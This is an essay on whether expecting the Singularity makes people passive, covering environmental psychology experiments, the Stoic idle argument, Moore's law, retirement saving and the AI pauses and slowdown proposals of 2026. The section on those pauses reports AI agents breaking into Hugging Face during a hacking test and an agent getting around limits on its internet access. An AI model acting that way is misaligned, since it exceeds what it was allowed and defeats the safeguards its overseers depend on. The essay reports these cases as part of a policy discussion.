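Nobody seems to call themselves a passive Singularitarian. The descriptions come from people who disapprove of passivity, and More, Anissimov and Thiel were all active in the movement. More reported what he had seen but gave no figures, Anissimov was answering a single article, and Sheldon Cooper is a fictional character.

That makes it mainly an accusation, although it probably fits some people. The lack of named examples is only weak evidence that such people are rare, because a person who thinks there is nothing to do has little reason to write essays or attend conferences. The size of a forum such as r/singularity doesn't show how common they are either. Most of its members probably don't work on AI, but that doesn't mean they think there is nothing to do, since people often follow a field they don't work in.

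It would be more informative to know whether the expectation causes people to do less. The closest experiments are about the environment.

### Does faith in science make people do less?

*Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (Meijers and Rutjens, 2014) reports four experiments on this question. Rutjens describes an earlier version in detail in his doctoral thesis, *Start making sense* (2012), so the published figures may differ slightly. The participants were mostly students in the Netherlands. In three of the experiments, they read one of two invented newspaper articles. One described science as advancing rapidly against disease and climate change, with floating cities and electric cars. The other described it as advancing, but often too slowly to solve urgent problems.

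One experiment measured the environmental attitudes and intentions of 41 students on a seven-point scale. Those who had read the optimistic article averaged 5.15, and those who had read the cautious one averaged 5.95. The students then imagined they were shopping and chose one product in each of six categories. Pacific Standard's *Faith in Scientific Progress Decreases Eco-Friendly Behavior* also describes this task in its account of the published paper. Readers of the optimistic article picked about two organic products and readers of the cautious one about three, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

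In another experiment, 84 people imagined managing a polluting factory and decided how much of the time to run its filters, at a cost of €0.2 million for each extra 10 percent. After reading the optimistic article, they chose 70 percent on average, compared with 83 percent after the cautious one. But the difference disappeared among participants who had first recalled an event they had fully controlled.

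Meijers and Rutjens explain the results with compensatory control theory. According to this theory, people want to see the world as orderly, and they can get that sense of order from their own actions or from a powerful outside force. If science seems to have everything under control, people feel less need to act. A superintelligence about to solve every problem would be an even stronger outside force, so the theory predicts the passivity that More feared.

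These differences are surprisingly large for a 420-word article. Small experiments tend to overestimate effects, and the factory experiment had only about 20 people in each of its four groups. In the thesis version, nobody read a neutral article, so we can't tell whether optimism made people do less or caution made them do more. The shopping and the factory were also imaginary.

The environmental experiments seem to have no published direct replication, and another test of the theory failed to support it. An influential earlier experiment had found that people believe more strongly in a controlling God after thinking about their own lack of control. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) repeated that experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found no such increase. Aaron Kay, who had led the original research,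 took part in the replication, which FORRT's database of replications lists as failed on its page *God and the government*. This result weakens the explanation the two lines of research share, but it doesn't refute the environmental experiments, which tested whether faith in an outside force reduces action, not whether a loss of control increases faith.

Later research on optimism and the environment is mixed. Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025), in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, studied the tendency to give good news about the climate more weight than bad news. Among 407 people, this bias predicted less environmentally friendly behaviour four weeks later, even after allowing for initial behaviour. But it didn't predict behaviour at the time of the test, and all the behaviour was self-reported. In *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo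 Pro-environmental Behavior* (2022), by contrast, optimistic messages led participants to do more for the environment.

One possible explanation is that the effect of hope depends on who is supposed to do the work. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change* (2026), one woman hoped for technical solutions that wouldn't require "people to change their habits", so there was nothing she needed to do herself. Telling people that recycling or voting will help gives them both hope and a task, much as Yudkowsky tried to do.

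None of these studies mentions the Singularity. They give some reason to take More's fear seriously, but they can't show whether years of expecting superintelligence make anyone passive.

### What people do about AI

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, nearly six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and just over half wanted more control. This is a reason to expect passivity, but not the kind More described. He was worried about people who did nothing because they trusted the outcome, while people who dislike AI and feel powerless may do equally little without that trust. The question was also about people's own lives, not their influence over the development of superintelligence.

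The best-known people who have given up ordinary plans because of AI are trying to change the future they expect. Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he wasn't putting money into a retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. He works to prevent that outcome. *Forbes* reported in the same year on a student who had left MIT because she feared that AI might kill her before she graduated. She took work with the Center for AI Safety, which tries to reduce that danger.

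A student who drops computer science because chatbots can write programs may not expect a Singularity. The student may just be worried about finding a job, as a weaver's child might have been in 1820.

Elon Musk gave advice much closer to passive waiting. According to press reports in January 2026, he said on Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots* that people needn't worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years, because it wouldn't matter. He expected AI and robots to produce enough to meet everyone's needs. The reports show what Musk recommends, but not how many listeners stopped saving, and a person who did stop might have had too little money to save anyway.

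Musk isn't just waiting for the Singularity himself, since he runs a company that builds AI. In his account, the builders have the most active role, while his audience has a passive one and would depend on his forecast being right and on someone sharing the wealth with them.

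## Does inevitability justify waiting?

People who wait for the Singularity usually think it will come whatever they do. For example, Musk's advice that nobody needs to save for retirement makes sense only if the abundance he expects is close to certain. People who reason this way may be wrong about how certain the outcome is, wrong that certainty would make effort useless, or both.

### Four claims that sound alike

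Statements that the Singularity is coming range from modest to extreme:

| Claim | Example | Could people still prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | Many critics accept this | Yes |
| It is likely | Max More's "highly likely" surge | Yes |
| It is certain if nothing intervenes | The conclusion of Chalmers's argument | Yes, by intervening |
| It is certain whatever anyone does | "It will happen - on its own" | No |

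Only the last of these is a claim that the Singularity is inevitable. *I, for one, welcome our Singularity overlord* (Filiba, 2012), the blog post the example comes from, calls the Singularity "the obvious logical conclusion" whether people fear it or embrace it.

Chalmers argued for something weaker, that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might destroy the necessary technology, or people might decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research. Lack of ability is not a defeater, so if engineers kept trying for centuries in good conditions and never succeeded, Chalmers would be wrong. Without this restriction, he would be claiming only that the Singularity will come unless something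 prevents it, which is true of any event.

Chalmers was cautious about dates too. He allowed that the process could take centuries, and in 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". He thought that even a small chance of a singularity made it worth asking how people could improve the result.

A glass pushed off a table will hit the floor unless someone catches it. That is very different from saying it will hit the floor whatever anyone does, and the difference matters most to someone close enough to catch it.

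### Kurzweil's river

Kurzweil came close to the inevitability claim in his exchange with More. He pointed out that two world wars had not slowed the trend, and argued that recessions are only small cycles on top of it. He said that after each one, including the Great Depression, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. He compared ethical and legal limits on particular technologies to stones in a river, which the water flows around.

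Stem cell research fits his comparison. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on cells from human embryos. Five years later, the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka reported turning ordinary mouse cells into cells with very similar abilities, with no need for embryos.

The history of computing is good evidence that progress can survive wars and depressions. It is much weaker evidence that people can't stop progress, because during those wars governments were advancing it and nobody was trying to stop it. British codebreakers used Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, and the US Army paid for another, ENIAC, to calculate the paths of artillery shells.

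More agreed with Kurzweil that a cultural rebellion was unlikely to stop technology worldwide, but he objected to calling progress inevitable. In More and Kurzweil, he said that history since the Enlightenment had made him wary of all such arguments, particularly when they named a date. He couldn't rule out a long setback, for instance after a terrorist attack with a very infectious disease. He also thought that local setbacks mattered a great deal to the people who suffered them, such as a woman who dies in childbirth because her culture refuses her medical care. Even if progress returned to Kurzweil's curve after ten bad years, people would have died during the delay.

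A 2010 article in The New Atlantis criticised transhumanists for relying on what it called "the argument from inevitability". It quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves believers of responsibility. One reader replied that nuclear weapons had been very nearly inevitable, given certain scientific discoveries and a world of competing states. The author accepted that some kind of technological change was probably inevitable, but said people could still decide which kind. He gave the example of cloning, which had seemed certain to spread and then largely disappeared from public debate.

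### Forecasts that people work to fulfil

In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that Moore's law, the most famous trend that seems to continue by itself, held partly because people in the industry expected it to. In his account, that expectation guided engineers' designs and investors' decisions, which helped make it true.

MacKenzie found the clearest evidence among supercomputer designers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, they broadly agreed on how quickly speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie he had decided that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told the designer to expect components about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by making several processors work at once. The forecast also kept designers from aiming much higher, because a much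 faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail.

Gordon Moore himself came to think that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

MacKenzie recognised that belief can't make every prediction come true. Many confident predictions about technology fail because of physical constraints. Mollick (2006) also questioned whether Moore's law deserves its reputation for accuracy. If the prediction didn't come true, it can't have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* takes a reasonable middle position. Physical limits affect how fast engineers can learn to make smaller circuits, but mass production also depends on demand and on what influential people say the pace should be.

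On his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly discussed a 1950s curve of rising vehicle speeds that correctly predicted a Moon landing decades earlier than even space travel enthusiasts expected. He asked whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or a sign of something deep in technology itself. Later events suggest that people's decisions mattered more. Nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972, although it is still physically possible. The American government had reached its goal and no longer wanted to pay for more landings.

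If trends depend partly on belief, waiting can help bring about an outcome the person waiting doesn't want. MacKenzie's example is nuclear missiles. Some people feared that more accurate missiles would make a surprise attack more tempting, but they thought no treaty could stop the work, so they didn't oppose it, and their silence made it easier to continue. Someone who fears superintelligence but considers resistance hopeless may be making the same mistake.

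### The idle argument

The idea that certainty makes effort pointless is more than two thousand years old. Ancient philosophers called it the idle argument. Cicero, in *On Fate*, explains it with the example of a sick person:

1. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to recover.
2. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
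4. There is therefore no point in calling a doctor.

"Fated" here means that a complete chain of causes produces the event, as defined in the University of Vermont's course notes on Stoicism, *CLAS 196/PHIL 196*. This needn't involve gods or magic. Cicero pointed out that the argument is no stronger or weaker if, instead of calling your recovery fated, we say it has always been true that you will recover.

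Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, thought that everything happens by fate, so he needed an answer to the argument that fate makes effort pointless. He replied that some events are fated only together with others. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. If Laius is fated to have a son, he is also fated to sleep with the child's mother. In the same way, you may be fated to recover because you are fated to call a doctor who cures you.

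The second step is wrong because your recovery, even if it is certain, may be certain only because you are going to call the doctor.

Some philosophers found the reply unsatisfying. Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, argued that if earlier causes fix everything, nothing is in our power. Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will* quotes a similar objection by Keith Seddon, a scholar of Stoicism. If earlier causes also made you call the doctor, he asks, in what sense did you choose freely? Chrysippus's example doesn't solve this serious problem about free will, but a sick person can decide whether to call without solving it. They only need to know whether a doctor would improve their chances.

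The argument for waiting for the Singularity has the same form:

1. Either the Singularity will come or it won't.
2. If it will come, it will come whether or not anyone works on it.
3. If it won't come, no work can bring it about.
4. Working on it is therefore pointless.

Even if a superintelligence were inevitable, that wouldn't justify waiting for it. If one arrives, it will be because engineers designed it, investors paid for it and factories made the chips. A forecaster may be sure it will arrive because they are sure people will do this work.

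The argument that inevitability justifies waiting is stronger when applied to one person. If an engineer leaves an AI company, the company can usually hire another, so "the Singularity will come whatever I do" may be almost true even when "the Singularity will come whatever anyone does" is false. The engineer should therefore ask what would be different if someone else had the job. The difference may be very small for routine programming, but it may be large if the engineer is the only person on the team who insists on another safety test.

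### What certain arrival leaves open

Suppose that superintelligence is certain to arrive. People could still affect when it comes, how safe it is and who benefits.

Even if the invention of nuclear weapons was inevitable, their spread was not. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because governments negotiated treaties, offered allies protection and pressured countries that tried to build a bomb.

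A safety project can be valuable even if it has no effect on whether superintelligence arrives. Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive, with a 60 percent chance that the result will be good for all eight billion people alive, and a large safety project raises that chance to 62 percent. Two percent of eight billion is 160 million, so on average the project does as much good as giving a good result to 160 million people who would otherwise have had a bad one. If 10,000 people contribute equally, each person's share is 16,000 people.

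The numbers are invented, and a badly chosen project could lower the chance instead. But they show that a person who waits has to believe both that the Singularity is inevitable and that nobody can change how good the result will be. Kurzweil's charts provide no evidence for the second belief, and he warned that technology could go badly wrong on the way. The same applies to a pessimist who does nothing because they are sure that superintelligence will kill everyone.

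Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has combined a belief in inevitability with a call for action. In January 2026 he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the same essay he warned of damage to civilisation unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought the size of the risk depended on what developers and governments chose to do.

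Amodei went further and claimed that the right choices could make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that careless developers could make the dangers much worse, but he did not agree that good management and moderate caution would be enough to avoid them. He pointed out that Amodei has to believe this, because otherwise Anthropic would have no justification for building such systems. That is a good reason to look for better evidence than Amodei's word, but it isn't a reason to wait, since Mowshowitz wants people to do more than Amodei proposes.

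### Saving money and staying healthy

Beliefs about the Singularity can also affect ordinary decisions. More told Kurzweil that a difference of 25 years in the expected date might determine whether it was rational to save heavily or spend almost everything.

Suppose that spending your money now instead of saving it gives you a benefit worth 1, and that having no savings when you are old would cost you 5. The cost disappears if money has stopped mattering by then. Call the chance of this p. The expected cost of not saving is 5 × (1 − p), so spending is better only if:

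1 > 5 × (1 − p), which means p > 0.8

| Chance that money stops mattering | Gain from spending now | Expected cost later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 4 | Save |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 | Save |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 95% | 1 | 0.25 | Spend |

A Singularity would not necessarily make money irrelevant. Someone might think there is a 90 percent chance of a Singularity before they retire, but only a 60 percent chance that it would make money irrelevant. That gives a 54 percent chance that they won't need savings, so they should still save. Money might even matter more afterwards, if machines took most jobs and people had to live on what they owned.

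The result also depends on a person's circumstances. If the harm of being poor in old age were 20 instead of 5, the chance would have to be above 95 percent to justify spending. For someone who needs the money now for medicine, the benefit of spending might be 4, so a chance above 20 percent would be enough. Musk would lose almost nothing if his forecast were wrong, but a listener who stopped saving because of it could end up poor.

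In health, by contrast, expecting a breakthrough strengthens the case for acting now. Suppose that regular exercise raises a 50-year-old's chance of being alive in 2050 from 80 to 84 percent. If medicine stays much the same, a person who reaches 2050 might live another 12 years, so the extra four percentage points are worth about half a year of life on average (0.04 × 12). But if doctors in 2050 can give everyone another 100 years, the same four points are worth four years, about eight times as much.

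The people More complained about drew the opposite conclusion, but a cure can't help someone who dies before it arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Neglecting exercise makes sense only if the cure is so close that exercise would hardly change a person's chance of living to see it.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

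In 2026 AI companies paused some of their own work, which is some evidence of whether people can slow AI down. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

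These pauses show that developers can stop when they want to. Other companies carried on, however, so the pauses don't show that anyone can stop the whole industry. Kurzweil could fairly argue that such pauses don't stop overall progress.

Amodei proposed a more general slowdown that month. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei called this "pacing the frontier" and linked to an open letter of the same name. Signing an open letter takes little effort, so it is weaker evidence that people will slow down than a company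 actually delaying a training run.

He had seen little sense in calls for a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to teach them much about the dangers, and he compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their systems safer. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the work he had in mind, including better monitoring, better tests and research into what happens inside the models.

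Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down. Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed.

President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter post from September. China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newsletter post concluded that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

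That was a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't support the inevitability claim, because a president who refuses to slow down could have decided otherwise. If each government refuses because it expects the other to continue, both expectations become partly self-fulfilling, as they did with missile accuracy. Amodei partly shares this expectation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he thinks halting AI is neither practical nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep advanced chips out of China while the West slows down, which gives the Chinese government a reason to distrust the plan.

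*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argued that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. In Karpf's view, technology develops in whatever direction makes money, and laws can change what makes money. For the same reason, he didn't want the industry to regulate itself, and he noted that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while Amodei's own company was ahead.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve the abilities of future ones. He asked for a law requiring all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent on the news, so investors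 don't seem to have expected the measures to cost the company much.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the voluntary wait was absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's proposal was like slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrected the 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver should stop the car.

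A simple calculation supports part of his complaint. Häggström imagines that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a dangerous level of ability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, under the proposed law, would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei said he wanted. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. By Amodei's own standard, the voluntary wait is much too short, and even the proposed law might not be enough.

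So far the pauses have had no obvious effect on the trend. METR found its near doubling in the pace of Anthropic's models in the same year, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that AI's help could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. But a two-week pause is only about 4 percent of a year, so it would hardly show in such figures even if all progress stopped during it. Nobody knows what a long, compulsory stop would do, because no government tried one in 2026.

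## Defending the technologies without predicting the outcome

Someone who doubts that the Singularity will come, or wants to delay it, can still want better medicines, faster research and devices that help paralysed people speak. Defending a technology on its own merits requires saying what it does for the people who use it, what harm it might do, and how good the evidence is. Defending it as a step towards the Singularity requires at least two more claims: that it leads there, and that people would be better off if it did. Both may be true, but tests of what the technology does now can't establish either.

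### Three technologies without a Singularity

Alzheimer's disease mostly affects old people, so a drug for it treats a disease of ageing. In 2023 Christopher van Dyck and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's who received either the antibody lecanemab or a placebo. Over 18 months the lecanemab group declined by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, and the placebo group by 1.66. The drug slowed the decline by 27 percent, but some doctors doubt that families would notice a difference of 0.45 points. Scans found brain swelling in 12.6 percent of the people on lecanemab and 1.7 percent of those on the placebo. A patient can weigh these results without predicting whether people will ever live to 200. Such a drug is also very far from ending ageing, because people who escape one disease of old age usually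 die of another. Demographers have estimated that even curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy.

The case for AI in scientific research is similar. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules to predict which ones kill bacteria, then used it to search a library of about 6,000 existing compounds. It picked out halicin, once studied by other scientists as a diabetes drug, which cleared infections with resistant bacteria in mice. This is good evidence that AI can find promising candidates, but weak evidence that halicin will become a medicine, since many drugs that work in mice fail in people. The danger doesn't depend on superintelligence either. In 2022 scientists at a small drug company reported that when they told their drug-design software to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, it produced 40,000 candidate molecules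 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

A brain implant can give speech back to someone who has lost it. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man whose motor neurone disease had made his speech almost impossible to understand. Their implant, with 256 electrodes, turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, and over eight months it got 97.5 percent of the words right. One patient is enough to show that this can work, but not how often it will. Surgery can cause bleeding or infection, and the patient depends on the manufacturer. When the company Second Sight ran out of money, more than 350 people were left with eye implants that nobody would repair. We learn almost nothing about how to copy a brain's 86 billion neurons by reading attempted speech from 256 electrodes, although some enthusiasts treat brain implants as a first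 step towards copying a mind into a computer.

### Carrico's objection to "superlative" promises

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, thinks promises like these damage the debate about the real research. He calls futurology "superlative" when it promises superintelligence, superlongevity (enormously long lives) and superabundance (plenty of everything for everyone). Carrico (2013) argued in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* that each promise starts from an ordinary problem and inflates it. Questions about secure and usable software become a project to build a superintelligence, those about medical research and access to health care become a quest for near-immortality, and those about public welfare become a promise that scarcity will end. He thought the results resembled an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good God.

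He also objected to talk of "technology" in general. At any time some fields are speeding up while others stall, so it makes little sense to be for or against all of them at once. The word "enhancement" hides similar questions, such as who benefits, what is lost and whose standards apply. A school that trains its pupils to excel in examinations may weaken their critical thinking, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is an improvement.

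Carrico's most concrete example of harm is about pensions. He complained that American senators quoted futurologists on rising lifespans to justify a higher retirement age, although the life expectancy of ordinary workers wasn't rising nearly as fast as the senators said. There is good evidence for his point about life expectancy. Hilary Waldron of the US Social Security Administration compared men who had reached 60 and found that the better-paid half could expect to outlive the worse-paid half by 1.2 years among those born in 1912, and by 5.8 years among those born in 1941. It is less clear that futurology did much harm here, since politicians who want to cut the cost of pensions have a reason to raise the retirement age without it.

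In an article published by IEET, a think-tank on emerging technologies, Carrico answered Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who had defended superlative ideas. Prisco hoped for a beautiful future and said that it "will be what we make of it". Carrico replied that nobody would disagree with something so general, any more than with "kittens are cute". He argued that all such supporters face a dilemma. If superlongevity only means better medicine, nearly everyone already wants it and it needs no special movement. If it means living for thousands of years, the goal doesn't help a doctor decide how to treat anyone.

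Some transhumanists accept part of this criticism. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agreed that superlative thinking was nonsensical and harmful in practice, but denied that transhumanism depended on it. Others still use the superlative vocabulary. The title of Pearce's (2026) manifesto, *Superintelligence, Superlongevity and Superhappiness*, keeps two of the three promises and replaces abundance with happiness.

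Carrico's advice to discuss particular technologies and people is sound, but he was too confident in his doubts about AI. He wrote in 2013 that Moore's law was no more likely to produce a superintelligence soon than a growing pile of abacuses was. Since then, more computing power has helped produce systems far more capable than he seems to have thought possible. He also gave examples of confused debate but did not measure how much confusion superlative promises cause.

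### When a large promise belongs in the assessment

Michael Anissimov accepted "superlongevity", "superintelligence" and "superabundance", the three words Carrico used as criticism. In a post quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance*, he called them "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He thought people could achieve superlongevity by repairing the damage of ageing faster than it builds up, and superabundance by building machines that copy themselves from cheap materials. He called the three goals "seemingly inevitable as long as civilization continues to progress". He thought there was no guarantee that anyone then alive would see them, but asked, "why not try?"

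A serious answer to that question is that trying costs money that could pay for other research, and that a superintelligence might be dangerous. A better defence of his position is that if there is good reason to believe a technology may have very large consequences, an assessment that leaves them out is wrong.

The smallpox vaccine would have been worth using even if the disease had survived. In 1806 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Edward Jenner, who had introduced vaccination, that future nations would know of smallpox only from history. This was a superlative promise by Carrico's standards, and it came true when the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The goal of eradication also changed what doctors did. They searched for each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it until the virus stopped spreading, rather than relying only on mass vaccination. A distant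 goal can therefore guide practical work, contrary to what Carrico's dilemma suggests. Roots of Progress' *The Unlimited Horizon, Part 2* criticizes most people's boldest hopes today for aiming only to remove evils, such as climate change and poverty. Eradicating smallpox was a goal of that kind, so such hopes can still be ambitious.

Suppose a research funder has to choose between two projects on ageing that cost the same. Project A would give patients 10,000 extra years of healthy life in total. Project B would give them 6,000, plus a 1 percent chance of leading to a treatment that gives a million people ten extra years each. That chance is worth 100,000 years on average (0.01 × 10 million), so B is the better choice. If the chance is really 0.01 percent, it is worth 1,000 years, and A is better, with 10,000 years to B's 7,000. If both projects are equally likely to lead to the treatment,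 that chance adds the same amount to each, and the funder should choose A. These numbers are invented, but the last case is common. A promise that "technology" will end ageing applies equally to every project in the field, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

Credible dangers belong in the assessment for the same reason, and someone who thinks only of the hoped-for outcome may leave them out. The novelist Charles Stross had suggested there might be grounds for heavy regulation of AI research. According to The New Atlantis, Anissimov answered that he and his allies would do "whatever it takes, within reason" to get a positive Singularity, and that if one country shut them down they would go to another. The magazine compared this to crusading totalitarianism, in which people judge what is reasonable by whether it serves the goal. The comparison is exaggerated, because moving a laboratory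 abroad isn't terror. But people in the first country would still have to live with whatever the laboratory built, even though their government had shut it down.

### Taking the idea seriously without promoting it

Scott Aaronson shared nearly all of Kurzweil's values but did not work for the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he wrote that he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button to end loneliness, disease and death. He considered the Singularity compatible with the known laws of physics, but guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia. He thought that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong one. He was also glad that a few clever people worried about the Singularity full-time, because that left others free to work on something else.

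In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was hard. Flying machines, he said, looked fifty years away or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five. This reply now looks better than Aaronson's guess. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, thought humanity couldn't put off dealing with advanced technology until it had solved its present problems, so different people had to work on both at once. That is compatible with Aaronson's own argument about dividing the work.

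Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, thinks the Singularity may be among the greatest risks and opportunities people face, but refuses to advocate it. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, Cannon (2016) writes that change too fast for humans to predict or control could be wonderful or horrible, and that it would be immoral to advocate something neither good nor evil in itself. He also rejects fatalism, since nobody can be sure that human choices make no difference, and people who believe they can help are more likely to try. He instead advocates transforming human beings into compassionate superintelligences, whether or not a Singularity happens. This goal is at least as ambitious as anything Kurzweil promised, but Cannon states which outcome he wants, so a reader can ask whether a particular technology makes it more likely.

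David Wood calls himself a singularitarian, even on his business card, but he means a set of views, not a wish. According to Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, these include the views that AGI is possible, could come within a few decades, would be very hard for people to control, and could have dreadful or wonderful results. Wood wants people to steer how companies develop and use AI, which he calls "Singularity Activism". In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) imagines travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. Instead of turning back or rushing in, they could look for a safe place to build a bridge.

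Wood was replying to an article by Max More, and much of their disagreement is about how to combine probabilities. More had borrowed a list of eight conditions that must all hold before AI threatens human existence, including that it is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all eight is 0.5^8, or about 0.4 percent. Wood objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in several different ways, and each one raises the overall chance. With four independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 percent.

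Both calculations are valid for the situations they describe, but More's is easy to misuse because the conditions aren't independent. For example, a deceptive AI that improves itself is more likely to be uncontrollable. If each condition had a 90 percent chance given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all eight would be about 43 percent. Having good evidence for the probabilities therefore matters more than whether they are multiplied or added.

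Max More worried that precautionary rules would prevent people from learning by trial and error. Wood accepted trial and error where a mistake would do only local harm, but not where it could ruin the world. He has since given more weight to the danger that a few people will control the most powerful AI systems. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), he argued that this deserves as much attention as controlling the systems themselves. He still thinks AI could provide abundance for everyone.

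### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky has expected superintelligence for three decades, but his view of what people should do about it has reversed. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he describes the argument that persuaded him in 1997. If life has no meaning, nothing anyone does matters, so that possibility can be ignored. If it does, humans have failed to find it, so they should build a superintelligence that can. He later realized he had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would necessarily do it.

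In 1997 or 1998, a debate about nanotechnology convinced Yudkowsky that humanity could become extinct. As he recalls in *Raised in Technophilia*, he kept his old plan but now justified it as a race against nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target of 2010 for an AI that could improve itself, though he preferred 2005. He wanted supporters to be ready to oppose or evade AI regulation, and he considered moving the project to Australia or China.

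In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes giving up the plan in late 2002, when he understood that a good argument for hurrying would not protect anyone if the AI went wrong. He told himself, "I'm not ready," and from then on wanted to work out how to make a superintelligence safe before anyone built one. In the comments, the AI researcher Shane Legg objected that safety would probably take longer to solve than AI itself, so a group that waited for it would not be first and would have little influence. Yudkowsky answered that researchers can't see what a problem requires until they stop thinking about their rivals. Two years later Legg co-founded DeepMind. He was right that others would go ahead, but that doesn't make going ahead safe.

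By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to solve the problem in time. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and said governments should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre to enforce it. His 2025 book with Nate Soares argued for a ban. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes an interview about the book in which Yudkowsky said a superintelligence might destroy humanity without wanting to, just as people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants.

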